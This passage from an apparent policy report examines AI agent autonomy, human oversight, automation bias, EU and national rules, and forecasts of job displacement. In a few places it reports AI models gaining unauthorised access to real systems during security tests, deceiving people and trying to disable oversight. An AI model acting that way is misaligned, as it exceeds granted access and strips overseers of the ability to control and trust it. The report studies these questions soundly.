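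Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) describes press reports in which American officials blamed outdated intelligence, over-reliance on AI and warnings that were ignored. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

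Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Requiring a human decision would put a person in the loop, but it would not establish what that person saw or how long they had. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but this is not the time each target received, because many people may have worked in parallel and planners may have prepared some targets long before the war.

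Outdated intelligence can also mislead people who have no AI. The United States blamed an old map for its 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The public record does not establish any of the three things investigators would need to show to attribute the deaths in Minab to overreliance: that the system presented the school as a legitimate target, that someone accepted this despite having reason and time to check, and that a slower process would have caught the mistake.

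### What single cases leave out

Cases become public when something goes wrong and somebody notices. An agent that prevents an error a clerk would have made does not make the news, nor does a firm whose job cuts go smoothly. A collection of failures can therefore show that a mechanism exists, such as an instruction that nothing enforces, but it can mislead readers about how often that mechanism operates.

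A deliberate search can find more cases, but it takes considerable effort. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 records found three, but missed a set of records that contained a fourth. The company then searched roughly 481 million records, using an automatic filter to pick out 9.2 million for Claude to review. This search found the same four cases and no others as severe.

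The figure of four in 481 million does not measure the risk of such an incident in ordinary use. The search covered tests, training exercises and internal logs, and an agent without internet access could not have caused this kind of incident however badly it behaved. A meaningful rate would count only cases in which an agent could have done the harm, and would require a reviewer able to recognise it. The main reviewer in this search was another copy of the model under investigation.

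Causes are even harder to establish because each case happened only once. A person who read the police tip would almost certainly have stopped it, so autonomy is a likely cause in that case. The New York lawyers could have stopped their filing but did not. Determining which outcome is more common would require records of the errors that human reviewers catch, and companies seldom publish those.

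## Surveys of workers and forecasts of job loss

When researchers lack records of the errors reviewers catch, they often survey workers. Surveys can show which tasks people would like to hand over to AI and how carefully they think they check its work. Forecasts of job loss are based less directly on observation, because they depend on guesses about how quickly employers will adopt AI.

### What workers want to hand over

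Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations on 844 computer-based tasks from their own jobs. For each task, workers first considered whether they enjoyed it and whether automating it might threaten their job. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want an AI to do the task for them if the AI could do all of it.

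The average rating was above the midpoint of 3 for 46.1% of tasks. Only about 7% of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6% averaged 2 or less. In arts, design and media, just 17.1% of tasks averaged above 3.

In 69% of the responses that were at least moderately favourable to automation, workers said it would free their time for more valuable work. That assumes they would keep their jobs and the time they saved. An employer might cut their hours instead, so wanting to hand over a task does not necessarily mean accepting displacement.

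The survey also introduced the Human Agency Scale, which has five levels of human involvement. The refund examples below are invented.

| Level | Meaning | A refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The agent handles the task alone | Reads the claim and pays it |
| H2 | The agent does best with a little human input | Asks a clerk about an unclear receipt |
| H3 | Agent and person are equal partners and do better than either alone | Works through the claim with a clerk |
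| H4 | The agent needs human input to succeed | Can't finish without the clerk's judgement |
| H5 | The agent can't function without continuous human involvement | Needs the clerk at every step |

Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts rate the tasks, based on what systems could do in early 2025. Workers chose a higher level of human involvement than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and a lower level for about a quarter. H3 was the workers' most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations. The experts put 16 occupations mainly at H1, including computer programmers and travel agents.

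Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", and interpret the answers as how much involvement workers want. But a worker might choose H4 because they expect the AI to fail without help, even if they would happily give the task up. In recorded interviews, 28% of participants expressed worries or negative feelings about AI. Of these, 45% doubted that it was accurate or reliable, while 23% feared that it would replace them.

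The scale also mixes autonomy with capability. H4 and H5 describe agents that can't do the task alone, so no level fits a clerk who wants to approve every refund even though the agent would get them all right. The survey is good evidence that workers think tasks need more human involvement than experts do, but weaker evidence that workers want to keep control for its own sake. This distinction will matter more as agents improve, because better agents remove the need for human help but not the desire for control.

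### What people say about their own checking

Lee and colleagues (2025), at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed 319 knowledge workers about their use of generative AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. The first result may reflect overreliance, or people may both trust AI more and think less when a task is easy, in which case their reliance could be justified.

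Anthropic asked 132 of its engineers and researchers similar questions in August 2025. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work. Anthropic takes this as a sign that its employees supervise Claude closely, but notes that they may have understood "fully delegate" in different ways. Some may have counted only work that needs no checking, while others may have included work that needs a light check.

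Anthropic also interviewed 53 of them. One feared losing coding skills mainly because supervising the AI safely requires them, a problem the company calls the "paradox of supervision". A senior engineer had learned what good code looks like from years of writing it, and thought a beginner would have to make a deliberate effort to learn this. Some engineers occasionally work without Claude to stay in practice.

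Their views on mentoring were mixed. One senior engineer was sad that junior colleagues asked fewer questions, but thought they now got better answers and learned faster. Less mentoring may therefore not always mean less learning, though a senior engineer who hears fewer questions is in a poor position to judge how much junior colleagues are learning.

The company's usage records are some evidence against close supervision. Between February and August 2025, the average number of human messages in a Claude Code session fell from 6.2 to 4.1, and the average longest run of actions without human input rose from about 10 to 21. The engineers may have checked the results afterwards, which these records would not show.

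Self-reports are weak evidence that people check AI output effectively, mainly because people can't report errors they never noticed. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, most programmers who missed a silent defect were confident in their code. Memory is also unreliable. Anthropic cites research by METR, an independent evaluator of AI, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI had sped them up. The Anthropic staff surveyed also gave their names to their employer, which sells the product, and people with strong opinions were probably more likely to volunteer. The staff's answers are more useful for identifying their worries than for estimating how many errors they miss.

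### Displacement and unemployment

Forecasters often use different measures of job loss. A worker who loses a job to AI in March and finds another in April barely affects the unemployment rate, and someone who gives up looking for work doesn't count as unemployed.

The investment bank Goldman Sachs forecasts that AI will displace about 9% of American workers, or about 15 million people, over ten years. Its earlier estimate was 6% to 7%, and it repeated the higher figure in October 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Labor Disruption* (2026). Joseph Briggs, who leads the bank's global economics team, explained the calculation in a July discussion published by Goldman Sachs. The bank assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%, then applies the historical relationship between such gains and displacement, which works out to 0.6% of workers displaced for each 1% of extra productivity.

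Briggs expects unemployment to rise by less than one percentage point in any year. American employers already create about 30 million jobs a year and eliminate 29 million. Creating jobs 5% faster would add 1.5 million a year, enough to match the forecast displacement. But the new jobs may not suit the displaced workers, or may pay less. In a September study described by IBTimes UK, the bank found that workers displaced by past automation lost more earnings than other people who lost their jobs.

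A simple formula shows why the ten-year period matters so much. If displacement is steady and people keep looking for work,

extra unemployment = share of workers displaced each year × average years without a job.

The table applies this to Goldman's 9%, in percentage points.

| Time taken to displace 9% of workers | Six months without a job | One year without a job |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.45 | 0.9 |
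| 5 years | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 2 years | 2.25 | 4.5 |

The same total displacement can therefore raise unemployment by less than half a percentage point or by more than four. The two causes also tend to occur together, because people take longer to find work when many others are looking. Goldman warned in its October analysis that a recession could have this effect by pushing firms to automate sooner.

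The forecast makes no explicit assumption about autonomy. It relies on the record of earlier technologies. If agents need less human supervision than those technologies did, each gain in productivity could displace more people. An earlier article from Goldman Sachs gave a range of 3% to 14% under different assumptions.

### The same number of jobs in half the time

JP Morgan's wealth-management arm describes a scenario in which AI displaces 24 million knowledge-worker jobs worldwide over five years. Rai notes in *AI adoption could put 24 million knowledge-worker jobs at risk* that the scenario is illustrative and that the bank thinks jobs are more likely to change than to be eliminated. According to *JPMorgan warns 24mn white-collar jobs face AI disruption over 5 years* (2026), companies in the scenario spend about $2.4 trillion a year on AI by the early 2030s, with half of it replacing labour.

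The bank also assumes that AI costs half as much as the workers it replaces, so the $1.2 trillion spent on AI would replace $2.4 trillion of labour, or 24 million jobs at $100,000 each. If AI cost a quarter as much as the workers, the same spending would replace 48 million jobs. The job total therefore depends almost entirely on the bank's assumptions about spending and prices. Autonomy could affect the estimate by changing the cost of AI, since an agent that needs a paid reviewer saves an employer less than one that works alone.

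If two-thirds of the jobs were in the United States, about 16 million Americans would be affected, almost the same number as in Goldman's forecast but in half the time. Not all of them would lose a job. Free Press Journal's *AI Could Displace 24 Million Knowledge-Worker Jobs Worldwide In 5 Years* quotes the report's forecast that much of the adjustment will come through "roles left unfilled rather than layoffs".

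Another part of the bank, J.P. Morgan Private Bank, makes a more direct argument about autonomy. It points out that Claude's success rate falls to 50% on complex tasks that would take a human expert 12 hours, so employers can rely on it only for simpler ones. It adds that a knowledge worker costs about $50 an hour and an AI chip about $2.50, and concludes that firms would already have replaced workers on a large scale if AI were capable of it. The point about reliability is sound for the models it describes, but the conclusion about firms is hasty. Firms may take years to reorganise around a system that already works, and the price of a chip leaves out the cost of checking its output.

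Neither bank is disinterested, though this doesn't make their forecasts wrong. Both advise investors, who would welcome large productivity gains without mass unemployment. According to the Miami Herald, JP Morgan has also cited the shortage of AI infrastructure, which would slow the replacement of workers, as a reason to invest in the companies that supply that infrastructure.

### Amodei's warning

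In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. J.P. Morgan Private Bank reports that he also expected AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs in that time.

American unemployment was 4.3% in January 2026, according to Goldman Sachs (2026). Even if the 9% of workers in Goldman's forecast all lost their jobs at once and none found another, unemployment would rise only to about 13%. Faster adoption could therefore account for the lower end of Amodei's range, but to reach the upper end, AI would have to displace many more people. To do that, it would probably have to do whole jobs with little supervision, because a firm that still needs someone to check each piece of work can't cut as many staff.

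In May 2026, Amodei suggested that the last 10% of a job will grow to fill people's day, a more hopeful view than his warning about job losses. The two views are compatible if jobs recover after a painful few years. His company gains when employers believe that AI can do most office work, but the warning also invites regulation and public hostility, so self-interest alone doesn't explain it well.

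### How fast employers will adopt AI

The economists in Goldman's July discussion who expect less disruption mostly expect slower adoption. Neil Thompson of MIT argues that even when an AI can do a task, an employer must also give it the information it needs, such as private medical records, and the whole system must be cheap enough to run. He adds that a spreadsheet does a narrow job with complete reliability, while AI does many jobs less reliably, so AI is a useful tool but a poor part of a process "that you can just forget about". Thompson is in effect forecasting that autonomy will stay limited, and his argument would weaken if agents became reliable enough to work unsupervised.

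Daron Acemoglu, also of MIT, expects net job losses of less than 2% to 4% over the next five years, because most employers still lack reliable, easy-to-use applications. He thinks agents would help most if developers built them into products that any company could buy. He expects larger losses over 10 to 15 years if investment keeps favouring AI that replaces workers. Unlike Goldman's figure, his subtracts the jobs that AI creates, so the two estimates are closer than they appear.

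In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tried to separate views about AI from views about the economy. They surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI professionals, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. Participants made forecasts under scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and matches them on cost and reliability. The scenarios described only what AI could do, so participants had to judge how widely employers would use it.

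The median economist expected unemployment of only 6% in 2050 even with rapid progress, compared with 5% if progress was slow. The AI professionals expected 8% with rapid progress. The economists' median forecasts for labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, differ more: 55% with rapid progress and 59.2% with slow. These medians imply that of every 1,000 adults, about 517 would have jobs under rapid progress and 562 under slow progress, a difference of 45. The number of unemployed would differ by only about three, so almost none of the lost employment would show up in the unemployment rate.

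The economists also expected employers to leave much of AI's capability unused. In the rapid scenario, their median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 24% of work hours in 2030. Many pointed to electricity and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. They may be right, but the survey displayed historical data prominently, which Karger and colleagues acknowledge could have pulled forecasts towards past trends.

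Disagreement about the pace of AI progress explained very little of the spread in the economists' forecasts. For participation in 2050, it accounted for 0.2% of the total variation. Disagreement about what would happen at a given level of progress accounted for about 40%, and most of the rest was each economist's own uncertainty. That 40% includes disagreement about the speed of adoption, the number of new jobs and the response of governments. The survey didn't fix the speed of adoption, so it can't show how much each contributes. Two economists may also have imagined quite different systems when they read the same scenario.

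Only about 3% of the experts invited completed the survey. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, funded the survey, so the forecasters had less commercial interest in the answer than a bank or an AI company would.

A separate panel forecast when AI will be good enough to do most office work. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines this as AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this will happen before 2100 and, if it does, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster said 2047.

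These dates may be too late. In April and May 2026, the experts also forecast how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. Their median answer was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

Jobs can also be lost before the milestone is reached. A call centre can replace its staff with a system that knows nothing about law or accounting, but a firm has little reason to replace an accountant with a system that costs five times as much. The milestone also doesn't determine how much autonomy employers will allow AI systems.

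## Laws and public policies on oversight and job loss

The law partly determines how much autonomy employers allow AI systems. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of some systems, and older rules give people a right to a human decision. Governments also have several ways to help people who lose work, most of which predate AI agents.

### Oversight under the EU AI Act

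The Act's oversight duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Euronews (2025) gives as examples software that analyses CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications. The Act's list also includes systems that help employers decide whom to promote or dismiss. An agent that issues refunds or writes code would not usually be on the list, and replacing workers doesn't make a system high-risk. If an insurer uses an AI system to help choose which claims handlers to dismiss, the duties apply to that system, but they don't apply to the agent that takes over the claims just because it replaced workers.

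The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system, and the deployer, which uses it. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026. If a bank uses such a system to assess loans, for example, its loan officer must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected results
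- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe stop with a button or similar control.

Providers need to make all this possible only "as appropriate and proportionate", and the safeguards must match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the setting in which it is used. A system that rejects applicants by itself should therefore have stronger oversight than one that only ranks them. But Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so it can be enough for someone to monitor the system and be able to intervene.

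The exception is software that identifies people remotely, for example by matching faces in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each independently misses 30% of false matches, both will miss only 9%, but the gain shrinks if one checker follows the other. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border and asylum authorities where it seems disproportionate, even though a false match there can lead to someone being detained.

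The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A bank could not comply by appointing a trainee who isn't allowed to overrule the system. The deployer must also monitor how the system works, suspend it if it appears to present a serious risk, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. But neither article sets a minimum time for each decision or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Mitchell and colleagues similarly criticize governance rules in general for listing what overseers must do but rarely considering whether they can do it at each decision.

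The duty on automation bias is particularly weak. The law requires providers to help overseers stay aware of the bias, but awareness is unlikely to be enough if even training doesn't prevent it, as the 2010 review found. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the uneven division of responsibility between providers and deployers. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the deployer decides whether the loan officer reviews 20 cases that day or 400. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards supporting the Act draw on current research into how people work with AI, and hold both providers and deployers accountable.

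Nobody has to comply with these duties yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI took effect six days earlier and postponed them, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as CV-screening software, from 2 December 2027 and to systems built into products from 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules*. It will therefore be at least a year before anyone can measure whether Article 14 improves oversight in practice.

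### The right to a human decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

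Article 22 of the GDPR covers any system that makes such decisions from personal data, including many that are not on the AI Act's high-risk list. But it applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it depends on whether a person took part in the decision, while the AI Act depends more on whether a person has the means to oversee the system. The word "solely" creates a loophole. A bank might argue that Article 22 does not apply because a loan officer clicks to confirm every rejection, even if the officer never opens the file.

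Courts have narrowed this loophole. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. That same year an Amsterdam appeal court found that Uber staff had played little more than a symbolic part in closing some drivers' accounts. Both courts looked at what the person contributed. But somebody has to bring a case, and a rejected loan applicant can't see how long the loan officer spent on the application.

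Newer rules on decisions at work are more specific about the human role. The EU's Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, covers companies such as delivery and ride-hailing apps. Under the directive, only a human may decide to suspend a worker's account or end the contract. The company must also protect employees who oversee its automated systems from dismissal or discipline for overriding them. This addresses a cause of overreliance that training can't, because employees who expect to be punished for disagreeing with the software have a reason to approve whatever it recommends.

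California's rules on automated decisions, which businesses must follow from January 2027, define what counts as human involvement in important decisions, including hiring and firing. To qualify, a person must know how to interpret the system's output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Britain has instead loosened its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which permits fully automated decisions in more circumstances, as long as people can contest them and obtain human intervention.

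All these rules protect people from decisions an AI makes about them. A driver can challenge an automated suspension, but has no similar right to challenge a company's decision to replace its drivers with self-driving cars.

### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms. He concludes that people can't provide the oversight the policies assume, and that the promise of oversight makes faulty or controversial algorithms seem acceptable.

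The policies can also shift blame. Suppose a benefits office uses software to flag possible fraud, and a caseworker with five minutes per file wrongly stops a family's payments. The software company can point out that its product only makes recommendations, and the office can point out that a trained employee made the decision. The caseworker then takes the blame, although other people chose the software and set the workload.

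Green's objection applies even if human reviewers catch some errors. Suppose officials working without software get 5% of cases wrong, while the software alone gets 10% wrong. The office would not use the software alone, but adopts it because a human reviewer is supposed to catch its mistakes. If the reviewer catches only 30% of them, the error rate is 7%. Review removes three errors in every 100 cases, but the public is still worse off than when officials worked without the software.

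He proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual reviewer to the institution. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. In the example, a trial would have revealed the 7% error rate before any family lost its payments.

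Later experiments support much of Green's criticism, including the one in which programmers missed most of a coding agent's silent defects. But "can't" is too strong a claim about human supervision in general. Advanced programmers did better, as did participants who had seen their earlier mistakes. Some forms of oversight evidently work better than others, which is a reason to require evidence that each one works.

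His alternative also has drawbacks. Evidence from a trial can go out of date when the provider updates the model, and reviewers may be more alert during a trial than they are six months later. Public approval is also designed for government, where citizens have a claim to decide how agencies treat them. A law could reasonably require a shop to prove that someone catches its AI refund agent's errors, but few people would want to vote on whether the shop can use the agent.

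### Whether a person should approve every action

In February 2026, Anthropic argued against laws that would go further than the AI Act by requiring a person to approve every action an agent takes. The company expects such a requirement to create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and considers it too early for the law to prescribe how people should oversee agents. It wants policymakers to ask whether people can effectively monitor an agent and intervene.

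Anthropic based this argument on the habits of experienced users, which are weak evidence because they may reflect complacency. Its later experiment with paid testers is stronger evidence. Anthropic reports that the testers refused only six of the dangerous commands that its automated check had allowed, so requiring human approval as well as the check would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

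Anthropic has a commercial interest and the setting was artificial, but this result still makes it hard to believe that requiring a person to click to approve every command is a strong safeguard. Such a rule would also be expensive, because the hypothetical refund shop would have to pay for about 17 hours of approvals a day, most of them for small refunds that nobody needs to check.

A narrower rule could require approval only for actions that might do serious damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes human involvement as important in fields such as finance, healthcare and policing, where a wrong decision can cause significant harm. But it says such involvement is often impractical, for example in chat services that answer millions of users. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

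Limiting the rule to irreversible actions would make it much less burdensome. In Anthropic's sample of software built by other companies, a person would have to approve only about eight in every 1,000 actions. The number would vary widely between uses, and irreversibility is an imperfect guide to harm. Sending a thank-you email is irreversible but rarely needs approval. A wrongly frozen bank account can be unfrozen, but its owner may miss a rent payment in the meantime.

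Users could also approve an agent's plan instead of each step. Anthropic says in *Trustworthy agents* that this moves oversight to the overall strategy, where users tend to want it most. A law that counted only step-by-step approval as oversight would give companies no credit for offering this. But approving a plan protects people only if the agent follows it, so a law that accepted plan approval would also need a way to detect when an agent deviates from its plan.

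Regulators could require companies to show that their staff stop errors, and let them choose whether to use individual approvals, random checks or continuous monitoring. For example, a bank might have to show that its staff stop at least 80% of serious errors before they harm a customer. It could test this by planting errors in ordinary work without telling staff which cases contain them. With 100 planted errors, a measured rate of 80% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

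This kind of rule targets overreliance more directly than an approval rule does, because a reviewer who approves everything without checking would fail. It would also fit Green's demand for evidence. But a company could plant errors that are easy to spot, so an outsider would need to choose them. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measuring how well people supervise is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff. A small business might also be unable to afford the test.

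An approval rule has two advantages that such a test does not measure. It leaves a record of who authorised an action, although Green's work suggests that the record may identify the wrong person to blame. It also creates work for people. In the refund shop, mandatory approval would have preserved only 15 of the 98 hours of labour that the agent removed. The share would be larger in jobs like the three-step example from Demirer and colleagues. But if reviewers catch few errors, customers would be paying for work that does little for them, and the government could support the same workers more directly.

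### Forbidding full autonomy

Some researchers think no approval rule or test is enough for the most autonomous systems. Mitchell and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should not build agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance, because these agents could override human control. They see many foreseeable harms in such agents and no clear benefit. They prefer semi-autonomous agents, which leave people some control.

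Their main historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared several warning systems and found the mistake. This is good evidence for keeping people in charge of nuclear weapons, but those people had independent sources of information and strong reasons to check them. A clerk who sees only an AI agent's own summary of a refund has no independent source to check and less reason to look for one.

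Mitchell and colleagues list job loss as a risk of making agents more helpful, so greater autonomy increases both the benefit and the risk. They also expect the risks from misplaced trust to grow with autonomy, but point out that people are more likely to misplace their trust in a system that is usually right. This complacency depends on reliability at least as much as on autonomy.

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, define full autonomy differently, as a system's ability to develop its own objectives without responsible human oversight. They give 12 arguments against it, including threats to human existence, job losses and blind trust. They would add human oversight even where full automation is possible and profitable, because they consider such oversight humane and think it would give workers a chance to learn new skills.

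Some of their evidence has little to do with autonomy. They cite a count of harmful AI incidents reported in the news, which stayed below 100 for about seven years and then rose to more than 600 after ChatGPT came out. AI use and press interest were also rising, so the count could have risen without any one system becoming more dangerous. ChatGPT also had very little autonomy in that period.

Adewumi and colleagues answer six objections. One is that people are a bottleneck, and that removing them would speed up progress in medicine and other fields. They reply that this would leave people with nothing meaningful to contribute and less control over their own lives. That is a serious harm, but it has to be weighed against the harm that delay does to others, such as patients waiting for a treatment. Another objection is that developers' safety measures are enough. Adewumi and colleagues respond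 by citing tests in which models from companies with extensive safety programmes still deceived people or tried to disable oversight. This reply is stronger, because recent security tests in which models broke into real systems support it.

More basically, both definitions miss most of the systems that displace workers or encourage overreliance. Neither a voice bot that replaces call-centre staff nor an agent that pays refunds without review needs to write code or choose its own goals, so a ban based on either definition would leave both legal. But a ban on all agents that write and run code would cover ordinary coding agents even when a programmer approves every command. A ban on full autonomy would do little about job displacement or overreliance, though it may be a reasonable precaution against losing control of very capable systems.

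Supporters of a ban also disagree about how long it should last. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) argues only that it is premature to deploy fully autonomous agents in complex real-world settings. Adewumi and colleagues reject any time limit, since some of their arguments would apply however good the technology became. As agents improve, the case for a ban weakens if the main concern is unreliability, but strengthens if the concern is that people should keep meaningful work and control over their lives.

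### Proposals in the United States and Britain

Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI by early December 2026, and none had become law. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is the most relevant to autonomy. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties and place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

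Making firms liable for customers' losses could change their decision to drop human review. The insurer in the earlier example saves 50 cents a claim by dropping an $8 review that prevents $7.50 of its own losses. Suppose the review also prevents $3 of losses to customers. If the insurer had to compensate them, dropping the review would cost it $2.50 more than it saved, so it would keep the reviewer. Liability therefore addresses both job loss and overreliance, while still letting firms drop reviews that cost more than the losses they prevent.

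The draft would make the developer liable even though the insurer decides how much autonomy to allow. The developer could respond by requiring human review in its contracts, charging more for unsupervised use, or raising prices for all customers. A court would have to decide whether an ordinary mistake, such as refusing a valid claim, counts as an "unintended action". Liability seems better suited to break-ins and deleted databases than to thousands of small errors that nobody notices.

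Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on 30 November 2026 for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

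The proposal is much more about controlling AI than about jobs. Its effect on overreliance would depend on what governments accept as oversight. A promise of "human control" could mean that a person approves every action, that a person can switch the system off, or that the oversight passes a test of how many errors people stop. Incident disclosure might be the most useful part, because researchers currently learn about few cases in which human supervision failed and even fewer in which it succeeded.

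### Policies for job loss

Some policies on job loss slow displacement, some help people recover from it, and others only show how much of it is happening. The table lists the mechanism each policy is meant to change.

| Policy | Harm addressed | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and reporting of AI-related cuts | Displacement | Gives workers time to search and reveals how many jobs are going |
| Worker consultation | Both | Lets staff challenge mistaken claims about what an AI can do |
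| Retraining | Displacement | Reduces the mismatch between old skills and new jobs |
| Wage insurance | Displacement | Makes up part of the pay lost in a worse-paid job |
| Income support | Displacement | Replaces income while people have no work, or regardless of work |
| Taxes on automation | Displacement | Make employers take account of costs they impose on others |
| Support for entry-level posts | Both | Keeps beginners in work and trains future supervisors |

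Most of the evidence on helping laid-off workers comes from people who lost their jobs for reasons other than AI, particularly competition from imports. It is a reasonable guide to how a laid-off claims handler might respond to help, but it is less reliable if AI takes over many occupations at once and leaves fewer jobs to move into.

**Notice and reporting.** American law requires many employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff. In 2025 New York State began asking on its notice form whether automation, including AI, had contributed to the layoff. The answers depend on employers' honesty, and the form misses jobs that employers never advertise. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large companies to report not only layoffs but also posts they had left unfilled because of AI. Since the payroll evidence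 points to reduced hiring of beginners, figures on unfilled posts would be more useful than a count of layoffs. But a manager who never opened a post may not know whether AI was the reason.

Reports could also help show whether greater autonomy increases job loss if they recorded how employers use AI, such as whether a person approves the system's work, checks a sample or sees only unusual cases. Researchers could then compare job losses under each arrangement, which payroll records don't currently allow. No evidence yet shows that reporting alone saves jobs.

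Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system on them. Employers do not need the workers' consent, and the duty does not cover many of the agents that replace workers. A separate EU law on collective redundancies requires employers to consult workers' representatives about ways to avoid or reduce large job cuts.

Earlier consultation might have prevented the job cuts that the Commonwealth Bank of Australia had to reverse. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2022) reviews research on worker representation and finds that it has either no effect or small positive effects on workers and firms. Consultation may therefore catch bad decisions but prevent few job losses where the AI does the work. It also excludes people the firm has not yet hired.

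**Retraining.** In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Hyman studied an American programme that paid for training and extended unemployment benefits for workers displaced by imports. Because some applicants happened to get a more lenient investigator, Hyman could compare similar workers who did and did not receive help. Those who did earned about $50,000 more over ten years, but the yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that time.

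Trials of training programmes aimed at particular industries have found substantial gains for low-paid workers. These programmes screen applicants and teach skills that local employers want. Choosing the right skills is harder when AI is improving quickly, since a two-year course may prepare people for tasks that an agent can do by the time they finish. Training people to supervise agents carries the same risk, because firms need fewer supervisors as agents become more autonomous.

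**Wage insurance** pays people who take a new job at lower pay. The same American programme offered it to workers aged 50 and over, covering half the gap between their old and new earnings, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose pay fell from $50,000 to $38,000 a year would be entitled to $6,000 a year, but the limit would reduce the two-year total from $12,000 to $10,000.

In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit for wage insurance. Those who qualified were more likely to be working soon after losing their jobs. Wage insurance rewards people for taking a job, and an early return to work limits the loss of skills and contacts. It works best if other jobs exist. It would do nothing for a graduate who can't find a first job, because there are no earlier wages to insure.

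**Income support.** Unemployment benefits also tend to miss new graduates, since people usually qualify through previous work. A guaranteed income would cover them. Vivalt and colleagues tested one in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), giving 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years and a comparison group $50 a month. Recipients were about two percentage points less likely to take part in the labour market and worked about 1.3 hours less a week.

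That is a modest reduction for a payment of $12,000 a year, but a temporary payment to some people doesn't show what a permanent payment to everyone would do. The main advantage of general income support is that nobody has to prove that AI caused a particular job loss. Such support addresses the loss of income but doesn't change employers' reasons for automating, and it can't replace the training a beginner would have received at work.

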